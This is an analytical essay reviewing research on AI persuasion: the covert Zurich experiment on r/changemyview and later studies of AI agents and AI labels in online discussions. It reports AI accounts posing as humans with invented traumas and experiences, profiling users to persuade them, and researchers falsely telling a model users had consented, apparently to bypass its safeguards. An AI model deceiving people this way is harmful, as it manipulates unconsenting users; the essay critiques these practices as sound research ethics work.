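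Ho reported in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the researchers started with 34 accounts and that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks. The other 13 averaged 10 to 15 comments a day. That must be their combined total, since 13 accounts each posting at that rate would have produced more than 15,000 comments in four months. The researchers called the number negligible compared with the community's daily average of 7,000.

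The researchers also wrote that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments, which they took as a hint that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. But Reddit had caught most of their accounts almost immediately. Users' silence is also weak evidence that nobody noticed, because someone who suspects a bot may not say so.

### The results

By the time they wrote the paper, the researchers had commented on 1,061 posts. They excluded posts that were later deleted, which left 478.

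| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalization | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 6.7 |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 6.2 |
| AI, community aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 3.3 |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | 1 |

The paper doesn't give the number of posts in each condition. An even split would mean about 159 posts each, which fits the width of the intervals. On that assumption, the comments earned roughly 29 deltas in the personalization condition, 27 in the generic condition and 14 in the community-aligned condition.

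Personalization therefore gained about two deltas over the generic condition, which could easily be luck. With samples of this size, the true effect could be from about 7 percentage points worse to nearly 10 points better. The experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit from profiling people only if that benefit were around 13 points or more.

The researchers also compared the AI with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. With personalization, the AI outperformed 99% of them, and 98% of the "experts" who had earned at least 30 deltas. The paper says this performance comes close to thresholds that experts associate with existential risks from AI, but about 29 deltas is little evidence for such a strong claim.

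The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas for the whole experiment, a success rate of 7.7%. That is a little under three times the human rate in the table. These figures probably differ from the paper's mainly because of the deleted posts.

### Problems with the human comparison

The researchers assigned posts at random to the three AI conditions, so the comparisons between those conditions are fair. But they didn't assign any posts to receive a human reply, so the human rate comes from the direct replies ordinary users chose to write.

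The researchers left out 583 of 1,061 discussions because the posts had been deleted, which may have favoured the AI. A poster who deletes a discussion after an hour has had little time to award a delta, so leaving out such discussions raises the success rate. The comparison is still fair if the researchers also left out deleted posts when calculating the human rate, but they don't mention doing so. If none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the AI's rate across all 1,061 discussions would have been about 6.6%, or 2.4 times the human rate.

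The AI accounts also spread their comments differently from human users. They normally commented once per post, whereas people crowd into popular discussions, where each comment has more competition. If one discussion has 10 human replies and another has 90, and each discussion produces one delta, the human success rate is 2 out of 100, or 2%. An equally persuasive commenter who replies once in each discussion has a 10% chance in the small one and a 1.1% chance in the large one. That averages 5.6%, nearly three times the human rate. The researchers report that their results held up when they accounted for response time, topic and readability, but they mention no adjustment for the number of competing replies.

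Ordinary users also write quick one-line replies, while each AI comment was chosen from 16 candidates. The comparison with experts partly answers this objection. But even compared with experts, the AI had the advantage that it could claim whatever experience suited its argument. An honest person who has never worked in a school can't claim to have taught for ten years. The experiment therefore measured how persuasive AI was when combined with invented identities, and nobody knows how well the same models would have done without them.

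For a fairer test, the researchers could have asked skilled human debaters to answer randomly chosen posts, one reply each and equally quickly.

### What a delta shows, and who gave it

A delta is better evidence of persuasion than a reader's rating of how convincing an argument sounds, because the poster has publicly conceded something, but the concession can be small. In the researchers' example, a discussion of teacher pay, the poster gives one delta to someone who raised factors the poster had ignored and another to someone who argued for paying all teachers more. Neither delta shows that the poster stopped believing in higher pay for shortage subjects. The researchers also never asked posters whether they still held their changed views a week later.

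People who post on r/changemyview are also unusual in that they have asked strangers to help change their minds. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that a chatbot that quietly argued against users' opinions on an economic policy shifted those opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations. Kalla studied a chatbot rather than comments, but the result is a reason not to assume that success in r/changemyview carries over to people who haven't asked for an argument.

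Alpert and Adams (2025) suggest in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* that the AI may sometimes have been persuading other AI accounts. Nobody verified that the posters were human, and a language model might concede more readily than a person. This would have affected all three AI conditions about equally, but it makes the overall persuasion rate harder to interpret.

Some of the supposedly human comments must also have come from AI, which would make the AI's advantage look smaller than it was. If 5% of them were AI-generated and 17% of those earned deltas, the real human rate would be about 1.9% rather than 2.7%. La Cava and colleagues found few AI-generated comments in most large Reddit communities during those years, so probably neither effect was large.

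Peer reviewers would probably have asked about the deleted posts and the number of posts in each condition. Because the researchers abandoned publication, these questions remain unanswered.

### From ethics review to legal threats

The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in 2024 as one of four studies in a project on whether AI could reduce political polarization. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* dates the request for review to April. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university said the committee had considered the study "exceptionally challenging". The committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with Reddit's rules.

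This advice wasn't binding. The researchers told nobody in the community beforehand and broke its rule against undisclosed AI, yet they wrote in their paper that the committee had approved the study. Both accounts may be true if the committee let the study proceed but recommended changes. According to The Decoder, the moderators also said that the researchers had added personalization without going back to the committee.

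The researchers contacted the moderators on March 17, 2025, after the experiment had finished. They apologized for breaking the community's rule but said the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication, arguing that publication would encourage others to experiment on the community. The faculty's ethics commission replied that it had investigated and issued the principal investigator a formal warning. It said it had no power to block publication, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks minimal.

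On April 26, the moderators told the community about the experiment. Two days later Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was sending the university and the researchers formal legal demands. Reddit also banned the accounts.

The university soon announced that the researchers had voluntarily decided not to publish. It promised an internal investigation and a stricter review process, in which the committee would coordinate with online communities before experiments. By the end of May the researchers had apologized again, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025).

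Neither the findings of the university's investigation nor any outcome of Reddit's legal demands appears to have become public. The formal warning is the only known penalty. The university declined to name the researchers, who were still publicly unidentified in 2026. They withdrew access to their paper, but Retraction Watch had already downloaded a copy. As a result, people still quote the "three to six times" figure, which the researchers have never had to defend.

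### What the comments contained

Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the accounts' AI-written comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, June 2026) analyzed 1,532 of them, with a median length of 226 words. The study used another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to label each comment for references to identity, ways of agreeing or disagreeing, claims to authority and eight kinds of biased reasoning.

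| Feature | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagrees with or corrects the poster | 93.3% |
| Cites outside sources such as laws or research | 74.8% |
| Concedes or acknowledges a point | 72.6% |
| Claims authority from personal experience | 64.7% |
| Refers to the poster's identity | 46.1% |
| Claims an identity for the commenter | 42.9% |
| Claims formal credentials | 3.9% |

The figures for experience and identity matter most for the ethics. A language model has no personal experience, so if the labels are right, almost two-thirds of the comments relied on experiences that never happened. The accounts routinely argued from invented experience, although reports about the experiment concentrated on a few shocking personas, such as the rape victim. They claimed personal experience much more often than formal credentials, which were rare.

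The 46.1% is a less reliable measure of how often the accounts used what they had inferred about a poster. Jaidka and Ahmed define this category as references to the characteristics of the person being addressed, but their examples include the words "Teenagers" and "American tourists" in comments about those groups. Such words can come from the topic of the discussion rather than from anything inferred about the poster.

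The most common kinds of biased reasoning were using a vivid case as evidence that something is common (43.8%), judging likelihood by resemblance to a stereotype (40.5%) and answering an easier question in place of a hard one (40.4%). In their summary, Jaidka and Ahmed also describe confirmation bias, the dismissal of evidence against one's own view, as especially prevalent. But it was fifth of the eight kinds in their own count, at 24.4%.

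Two people checked the bias labels on a sample of 400 and agreed with the model about 95% of the time. Jaidka and Ahmed treat this figure as an upper limit because they had used the same sample to improve the instructions. They checked the identity labels on 100 cases and relied on earlier work to validate the authority labels.

They also conclude that the accounts argued very differently from people, who make fewer claims to authority and disagree less often. However, their human figures come from other studies rather than from the same discussions. A 226-word comment also has more room than a short one for a concession, a citation and a personal story. The archive doesn't include which model or condition produced each comment, so it isn't enough to determine whether the false experiences helped win deltas.

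### The case for secrecy

The researchers' best argument is that anyone who uses AI to manipulate opinion will do it secretly. Earlier studies of AI persuasion often paid people who knew they were in an experiment. Such participants may be on their guard or give in because they think the experimenters want them to. In a statement Ho quotes, the researchers said that experiments with consent can't show how people behave when they are "unaware of persuasive attempts".

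They also argued that the risk to each person was low. Everyone who posts in r/changemyview has asked for counterarguments and expects to get them from anonymous strangers, some of whom may be lying. One more misleading comment on teachers' pay adds very little to that risk, and the knowledge gained could help protect millions of people from propaganda. In a Reddit comment quoted in the AI Incident Database, the researchers said "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions".

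Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that high social value can sometimes justify deception in research. Even Logan MacGregor, a moderator who felt violated by the experiment, thought the researchers were well-meaning and right about the challenge AI poses.

### Why consent mattered here

The posters had invited counterarguments from members of a community whose rules banned undisclosed AI. Asking for counterarguments didn't mean they had agreed to receive them from a hidden AI, even if the exchange did them no harm.

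Consent protects people from harm, and it also lets them refuse to take part for reasons of their own. Some of these posters might have objected more to the profiling than to the comments. Their old posts were public, but someone who mentions a local football team in one community and complains about a pension in another hasn't published where they live and how old they are. The researchers had a model put such details together and used the result to try to change the person's mind.

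In the prompt for this profiling, which 404 Media reproduced, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". Trott presumes that they did this to get around the model's safeguards. The false claim suggests that the researchers knew such profiling would normally require consent. The profiling, perhaps the most intrusive part of the experiment, produced no measurable gain in persuasion.

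The false identities also make the claim of low risk hard to accept. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst defines a low-risk study as one with only the risks of daily life. She thinks the invented trauma therapist probably disqualified this one, because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. Strangers on Reddit do share them all the time, and some make them up. But an abuse survivor who opened up to a supposed fellow survivor, and later learned that it was software, could reasonably feel worse about a university having arranged the deception than about being lied to by another user.

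Trott also finds the researchers' position inconsistent, because if secret AI persuasion is dangerous enough to need urgent study, no one should assume that this instance of it was harmless. A reasonable reply is that the danger may come mostly from scale, and a thousand or so comments on assorted subjects won't swing an election. But that addresses only the worry about public opinion, not any harm to the individuals whom the accounts deceived about rape or race.

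### Harm to the community

Some of the harm fell on people who never received an AI comment. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't. The experiment's effect on trust is hard to judge because undisclosed AI was already spreading on Reddit and nobody measured trust before and after. Still, the researchers chose a community that depends on people arguing in good faith, and volunteers had to handle the consequences.

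Hurst would have required the moderators' permission, comparing r/changemyview to a school that researchers ask before studying its pupils. The moderators say they would have refused, though they do help researchers who approach them in advance. They told Retraction Watch that they objected to both the lack of notice and the manipulation of members.

If researchers always needed permission, communities with something to hide could keep them out. Had the Zurich team been investigating whether moderators discriminate against some members, asking those moderators first could have ruined the study. But the team was studying how persuasive AI is in general, which didn't require this particular community. Moderators also can't consent on behalf of an individual whose history a model is about to profile, so their permission would not have fully resolved the issue of consent.

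Critics disagree about how serious the wrong was. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Trott also considers it unethical but doesn't think it was an especially bad violation. It was clearly far less serious than the medical abuses that led to modern consent rules. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias condemn it but defend experiments on technology's effects. Researchers who do such experiments openly have particular reason to be angry, because platforms and communities may now trust them less too.

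### Whether there was another way to find out

OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness using r/changemyview, without posting anything there. It took existing posts and the human replies to them, had its models reply to the same posts, and collected ratings of how persuasive the replies were. OpenAI reported that replies from GPT-4o and its o1 models had roughly an 80% to 90% chance of being more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* rated the newer o3-mini about as persuasive as human writers, but no better than the best of them.

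GPT-4o was also one of the models in the Zurich experiment, so the offline test had tested much of what that experiment did. Without deceiving anyone in this community, it supported the main qualitative finding that a language model can write better arguments than most commenters there.

An offline test can't show whether someone who holds an opinion will change it, even partly. An outside rater may admire an argument about teachers' pay without caring about the subject. A random human reply is also a weak comparison, since many replies are poor, and the AI's reply could be rated higher without persuading anyone. The Zurich experiment improved on this by recording concessions from real posters who didn't know that AI was involved, but the uncertainties about deltas and the human rate limit that improvement.

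Researchers could have obtained much of that realism with consent. For example, they could have recruited several hundred people who enjoy online debates and told them that some of the replies they received over the next six months might come from AI. Participants would have known the general risk but not which replies to suspect, just as patients in a drug trial know they may get a placebo. Some would have been warier than usual, at least for the first few weeks, but the researchers could have followed up later to see whether their opinions had really changed, which is impossible with anonymous posters who never agreed to take part.

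Other researchers have used parts of this approach. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports large persuasion experiments with informed consent, and *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes an experiment in which people agreed to take part, talked to an AI with a hidden motive and got a full explanation at the end. Even on Reddit, the accounts used in *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025) were identified as research bots in their profiles, though the paper acknowledges that some people may not have looked.

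None of these designs exactly reproduces the experience of someone who has no idea that AI might be present. Covert research might be the only way to study that experience. But to justify the deception, the researchers needed to show that being unaware made a large and important difference, and that their experiment could measure it. They had no comparison group of people who knew that AI might reply, so they couldn't measure that difference.

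### Telling people afterwards

Hurst would allow some research without prior consent if the risk is low, no other method will work and the knowledge is valuable enough. The researchers would then have to tell the participants as soon as possible, explain why they didn't ask for consent, and let them withdraw their data.

The Zurich researchers had planned to disclose the experiment to the community when it ended, and they did inform the moderators. But an announcement 40 days later wouldn't reach a poster who had stopped visiting. Using software to send a private message to each of the roughly 1,500 people whose posts had received an AI reply would have been easier than writing 16 candidate replies to each of them. The message could have identified the AI comment and offered to delete the person's data and inferred profile.

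For *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), other researchers used automated accounts, some of them posing as human, to give awards to Reddit users without their consent. They decided against sending the users a message of this kind afterwards, arguing that people see so much on Reddit that they were unlikely to remember the award. That is plausible for a small token of appreciation, but much less so for an exchange about someone's own opinion, especially one in which they admitted to changing their mind.

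Disclosure can correct a false belief. Someone who softened their view of sexual assault laws because of a survivor's story would be worse off if the researchers had never revealed that the survivor did not exist. Withdrawing their data also gives participants some control over what happens next.

But neither gives them the choice they would have had beforehand. By the time the message arrives, a model has read their posting history and the conversation has taken place. Even if 95% of participants said afterwards that they didn't mind, this would show only that most would probably have agreed if asked. The other 5% would still have taken part in an experiment they would have refused.

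## How users respond when AI joins a discussion

The Zurich experiment couldn't show how much its secrecy mattered. Other researchers have varied whether AI takes part in a discussion, how it is labeled, or both. In their experiments, AI agents gave people more replies and more arguments to consider. Labels often changed how much people trusted a text or how good they thought it was, but did little to stop it from persuading them.

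If a bot joins a discussion about heat pumps and points out that nobody has mentioned insulation, people may take up the point because it is useful or ignore it because a bot made it. Researchers can't separate these reactions by only adding the bot, or measure what the bot contributes by only changing whether a comment is labeled as AI-generated.

### A bot that raises missing arguments

Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, varied both. They recruited people in the UK through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and put them in groups of four or five to discuss for ten minutes whether health care should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, the bot compared the conversation with a list of arguments the researchers had compiled from a survey of 66 experts. It then posted an argument that nobody had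 made, starting with "Have you considered".

The first experiment had 1,786 participants and the second had 2,611. Some groups had no bot. In others it appeared as "Alex", which implied that it was another participant, or as "Alex (Moderator)". The second experiment added "Alex (AI Participant)" and "Alex (AI Moderator)", the only names that disclosed what Alex was. The table gives the average number of different arguments that the people in a group made, leaving out the bot's own comments:

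| Name of the bot | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Alex | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Alex (Moderator) | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | not tested | 16.4 |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | not tested | 16.6 |

Across all groups with a bot, the number of arguments per participant rose by 0.24 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.11 in the second, where only the two moderator versions had a statistically significant effect.

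The bot could post three arguments in a discussion, and the groups gained between 0.8 and 2.0 arguments. People may therefore have added few ideas of their own, since a participant who took up the bot's point about reliability would count as having made that argument. Vuk and colleagues acknowledge that people may have adopted the bot's arguments or thought of new ones because of them. Even if people only adopted the bot's arguments, they engaged with points they would otherwise have missed.

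The AI label made no statistically significant difference. The moderator raised the number of arguments by 0.23 standard deviations without the label and by 0.15 with it. But the published significance levels suggest that the label could have removed most of the effect or none of it.

Although the discussion covered more ground, participants didn't feel better represented. In the second experiment, they rated it 0.19 standard deviations less representative with either moderator, whether or not the moderator was labelled as AI. They also felt that people had less opportunity to contribute, although the bot didn't change how evenly people shared the conversation. The researchers suggest that the bot interrupted, since it chose missing arguments at random, whether or not they fitted the conversation.

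### AI agents in a student discussion

Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, tested agents that reply to people more naturally. In November 2026 they invited 221 students from an American marketing course to discuss Thanksgiving memories over four days for extra credit. The nine threads were split evenly among three conditions: no AI, generic agents, and agents with personas based on the writing styles of real Reddit users.

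The consent form told all students, including those in threads without AI agents, that agents might take part. The agents had the same kind of display names as the students and were not labeled as AI. In threads with agents, the software gave one of the four agents a chance to reply after every two human comments, so AI wrote about a third of the comments.

| | No AI | Generic agents | Persona agents |
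|---|---|---|---|
| Students who posted but got no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Comments per student | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Replies to other students, per student | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| "Felt heard", out of 7 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Thought that someone was AI | 61% | 66% | 64% |

The students couldn't reliably tell which threads included AI. About 65% of those in threads with AI agents suspected that someone was AI, compared with 61% of those in threads without any. The warning on the consent form probably made everyone suspicious. The students were also asked about the whole thread, so the result doesn't show how well they could pick out individual AI comments.

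Generic agents asked questions in 68% of their comments and used first-person words such as "I" or "my" in only 7%. Persona agents asked questions in 54% of their comments and used first-person words in 94%, often to share personal experiences that no language model has had. Students answered 31% of the generic agents' comments and 24% of the persona agents', but the difference is only four or five replies and may be chance. In one exchange, a student recalled that the family dog had eaten the holiday meal. A generic agent asked whether there was enough left to salvage dinner, and the student came back to continue the story.

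In the study by Chakraborty and colleagues, AI agents made it much less likely that a comment would go unanswered, but there is little sign that they got people to write more. The share of students who posted a second time was almost the same in all three conditions, between 55% and 58%. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that quick replies keep people in a discussion, because students who got a reply within five minutes usually posted again. But students who were still active were also more likely to be there for a quick reply.

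The students' comments also covered a wider range of subjects in threads with AI. The average similarity between human comments, measured by software that compares their meaning, was 0.40 without AI, 0.30 with generic agents and 0.31 with persona agents. This is surprising because the same researchers found in simulations that AI comments were much more alike than human ones. The agents may have led people away from obvious subjects, such as football.

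With three threads in each condition, however, one talkative student could make a considerable difference. Even if the generic agents had no effect, there would be a one in ten chance that all three threads with them had a wider range than all three without AI, or that all three had a narrower range.

### Tools that help people write comments

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) gave AI tools to the people in a discussion instead of adding AI accounts. Their 680 participants, a representative US sample, discussed cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income in groups of five, for ten minutes per topic. Some groups had no AI. In each of the other groups, all members had the same tool: a chatbot beside the thread, suggestions for starting a conversation, feedback on drafts, or ready-made replies that agreed, disagreed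 or stayed neutral. Participants knew about their own tool, but the researchers didn't tell them whether any comments they read were AI-generated.

All four tools made comments longer. The chatbot raised the average from 19 words to 29. People who had the chatbot or the ready-made replies became more likely to say AI would encourage them to join online discussions. Group members contributed more equally when they had the conversation starters. But all the participants had agreed to take part for payment, so the experiment can't show whether such tools would draw in people who normally only read.

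All four AI tools led to more "dislike" reactions. Participants in the groups with the chatbot or conversation starters found other people's comments less informative and lower in quality than participants without AI did. Participants also rated the replies they received lower, except in the groups with ready-made replies.

Møller and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between the interests of writers and readers, because AI makes it easier to write comments that others find generic. That is plausible, but people may also have rated comments lower because they suspected AI. Participants without a tool thought that 14% of the others in their group had used AI, compared with 38% to 44% in the groups with tools. Participants who had a chatbot could guess that the others had one too. Yet only 13% to 16% of the comments in the chatbot groups shared wording with the chatbot's answers. The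 researchers could have separated the two explanations by asking outsiders who didn't know about the tools to rate the same comments.

Joos and colleagues' LinkedIn experiment comes closer to that test. Participants rated each post, with no labels or mention of AI, before the researchers asked them which ones AI had altered. On a five-point scale, AI-altered posts scored 0.02 points higher for trustworthiness than human ones (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.13), so AI editing had little or no effect on average when nobody had mentioned it. Participants who said afterwards that they had judged posts by whether they sounded like AI tended to rate the altered ones lower, but the correlation was weak.

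Posts to which the model had added a new idea scored 0.23 points higher for trustworthiness than posts it had only refined. An AI-assisted comment can apparently gain trust from the part that least deserves it, since the human author had neither supplied nor checked the added idea and readers had no way of knowing this.

The ready-made replies in Møller and colleagues' experiment may also have influenced what people said. Participants chose an agreeing reply 49% of the time, a neutral one 30% and a disagreeing one 21%. In discussions of universal basic income, they chose an agreeing reply 51% of the time. It isn't clear whether the tool made people agree more, since they might have agreed just as often in their own words.

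### The same award from a "human" and a "bot"

The experiments so far took place on platforms that researchers had set up or imitated. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* ran on Reddit itself between April 2025 and January 2026 and tested the effect of apparent identity. The researchers picked 2,442 recent posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users in 12 communities, including r/books and r/personalfinance. They randomly assigned each to receive either no award or a one-dollar award with a short message.

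The message began with either "Hi, Reddit stranger" or "I'm a bot, beep boop". It then praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. The researchers chose the reason at random, so the praise had nothing to do with what the person had written. The same software ran the "human" and "bot" accounts, so only their apparent identity differed.

Award recipients were more likely to send a private message back to an account that seemed human. They were also more likely to reply if the account had praised their logic or morals than if it had mentioned a lottery. But the awards didn't make people post more. Those who won the bot's lottery wrote less over the next 12 hours than people who received nothing.

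That last result is weak evidence that bots put people off. The researchers had planned to correct for the number of comparisons they made but reported uncorrected results. The lottery effect was strongest on the number of words written, with a p-value of 0.009. Multiplying that by eight, because they compared eight kinds of award with no award, gives 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The study also tested a one-line message with a badge, and a comment that responds to what somebody said might have more influence. The researchers had considered adding comments by GPT-4 but found them too generic and repetitive to pass as human.

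The London School of Economics gave the experiment ethical approval, although nobody in it had consented. The researchers acknowledge using mild deception. They tried to limit the risk by avoiding communities about politics or mental health and filtering out posts on sensitive subjects. They decided not to collect more data because the awards didn't seem to benefit anyone.

The researchers planned to publish a Reddit post afterwards that would list the accounts and describe the study, rather than contact each award recipient individually. That seems inadequate for recipients who had written back to thank someone they believed was human. The researchers downloaded those private messages and could easily have replied with an explanation.

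### Labels, trust and judged quality

Labels can change how people judge a comment even when its text stays the same. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 Americans 32 comments each on news stories. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no labels. People had in fact written all the comments with AI assistance, as the researchers explained at the end.

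| Label | Logic of the flawed comments, out of 5 | Trust in the commenter, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Compared with no label, the "human" labels raised people's opinion of the comments, while the "AI" label didn't lower it. The "human" labels mainly helped unsound comments, as people rated the sound ones about equally under every label. People also spent about three minutes less on the task when the label put a human first, which suggests that they were reading less critically.

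This is a reason to be careful with the "verified human" badges that platforms might attach to accounts. If a badge makes readers less critical, they could be more likely to trust bad advice that a verified person has pasted from a chatbot. But the difference of almost a full point is remarkably large, and other researchers should check whether it holds up. The participants had also just been introduced to logical fallacies, so those who saw no label may have been unusually alert.

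People took the label "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas that AI had polished, and "AI with human assistance" to mean AI's ideas that a person had polished. A neighbour who had a chatbot fix the grammar of a comment about heat pumps would prefer the first label. A single "AI" label would not distinguish that comment from an answer pasted from a chatbot.

An AI label may reduce trust more when readers believe that some of the other texts are human. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people, in which researchers attributed some to AI. The attribution lowered trust only when participants thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles, which the researchers called the "Replicant Effect". This could explain why the "AI" label in Nahar and colleagues' study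 had so little effect, because nobody there saw differently labelled comments side by side. Real comment sections mix human and AI text, so a labelled comment might lose more trust there.

Studies of AI labels on news and science content have had mixed results. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a news article about a proposed policy to a representative sample of 3,861 people in the UK. Those who saw an AI label thought the article was less accurate and were less interested in the policy. The Debrief reports an experiment with more than 400 people in which AI labels reduced trust in correct scientific posts but made false ones more credible. A label with that effect would be worse than no label, but this is only one fairly small study.

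### Labels and persuasion

People can think less of a text and still come to agree with it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, an AI label made the article seem less accurate to readers but didn't change their support for the policy.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested persuasion more directly. About 1,500 Americans read AI-generated messages about policies such as salaries for college athletes and imports of prescription drugs. The researchers attributed the messages to AI or to a human, or left them unlabelled. Labelling the messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. According to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*, the researchers chose policies that were neither widely discussed nor sharply disputed. Readers with strong opinions might use an AI label as an excuse to dismiss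 a message they already disliked.

Stronger warnings don't seem to help much either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that flattered them and took their side. A banner disclosing that the chatbot was AI had no significant effect on how they saw it, probably because people in a one-to-one chat with a research chatbot already assume it is AI. A banner that described the flattery and its effects lowered their rating of the answers by 0.14 standard deviations but had little effect on how much the advice influenced them.

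Readers might reasonably be persuaded by an argument even when it is labelled as AI-generated. If a bot points out in the heat-pump thread that a poorly insulated house needs a larger pump, anyone can consider the reasoning or look it up. But a bot's claim to have used a thermostat for two winters is worthless once readers know that it comes from software. Labels should therefore matter much more for comments that rely on personal experience, as most of the AI comments in the Zurich experiment did. The persuasion experiments tested policy messages, a news article and advice, so they don't show whether labels would protect people from invented personal experience.

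### Whether labels make unlabelled comments seem human

If a platform labels some AI comments, readers may assume that people wrote the others. The best evidence on this comes from a study of pictures. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with images that AI had generated or altered. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants had to say whether the event in each picture had really happened.

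Either label lowered the perceived authenticity of images carrying it by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.27 standard deviations). Participants who had seen labels rated the unlabelled images 0.019 higher (0.057 standard deviations) than the group without labels did, a side effect about a fifth as large as the main one.

Some of that side effect was justified, because it made sense to trust unlabelled images a little more. Six of the 12 images involved AI, and the researchers labelled three of those, leaving only three among the nine unlabelled images. Trust rose by 0.024 for real photographs and by 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, though the second increase could be zero. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that the study was too small to establish whether the two increases differ.

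Whether partial labelling does more good than harm depends on what share of AI images a platform labels. If it labels 50 out of 100, then by those estimates the labelled images lose a total of 50 × 0.09, or 4.5 points of perceived authenticity, while the unlabelled ones gain 50 × 0.011, or about 0.6. If it labels only ten, the loss is 0.9 and the gain about 1.0, so labelling would make AI images slightly more believable overall. In practice, readers would probably draw weaker conclusions from labels they rarely saw, which would reduce the harm.

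Earlier research on fact-checking warnings found the same pattern, known as the implied truth effect, in which people find headlines without a warning more believable when other headlines have one. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* notes that the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) lists further studies in which AI labels reduced belief in true claims or increased belief in unlabelled misleading content.

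It's unclear how well this applies to comments. Pawelczyk and colleagues asked whether events had happened, not whether a person had made the post. An AI-generated comment about heat pumps may be accurate, unlike an AI-generated picture of an event that never took place. Nahar and colleagues' participants gave unlabelled comments about the same ratings as those labelled "AI", so they didn't treat a missing label as a sign of human authorship. But the participants who rated the unlabelled comments saw no labels at all, so they had no reason to read anything into their absence. A direct test would be to label only some of the AI comments in a thread and ask readers who wrote the rest.

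### Surveys, simulated platforms and live sites

Surveys are best at isolating a label's effect, because researchers can show everyone the same words. But if people wrote every text, as in the Airbnb experiment, the results show how readers respond when they believe AI was involved, not how they respond to actual AI writing. Joos and colleagues instead varied the writing and left out labels. Neither design can show whether a label changes readers' reactions to a polished AI comment more than to a clumsy human one, because that would require putting each label on both kinds of text. Survey participants also have to read and rate every item, while someone scrolling through a thread may skip a labelled comment.

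On a simulated platform, people can answer each other and the AI, so researchers can see whether a bot's comment changes what others write. But group members influence one another, so the number of groups or threads matters as much as the number of people. Vuk and colleagues had hundreds of groups, enough to detect fairly small effects, whereas Chakraborty and colleagues had nine threads. The earlier study "LLMs Among Us" also used a private platform, but every round included bots, so it couldn't show how the discussions would have gone without them.

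Ten minutes of conversation may also be too short to show how people feel about AI participants once the novelty wears off. Yu, Wu and Lan (2026), in *When Nobody Around Is Real*, asked 20 people to keep a diary for seven days while using Social.AI, an app where all of a user's followers are openly AI. Some enjoyed the instant attention at first, but many of these good experiences gave way to fatigue as the replies became repetitive and flattering. The study had no comparison group, and an app without other people is an extreme case. Still, a bot that makes students feel heard at first could annoy them a week later.

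Live sites provide the most realistic evidence, since people there have their own reasons for posting and aren't trying to please a researcher. The Reddit award experiment shows the disadvantages of studying live sites. Users' activity varied so much from day to day that small effects would have been hard to detect, and the researchers usually couldn't tell whether someone had read the message. They also had to forgo informed consent to keep the situation natural.

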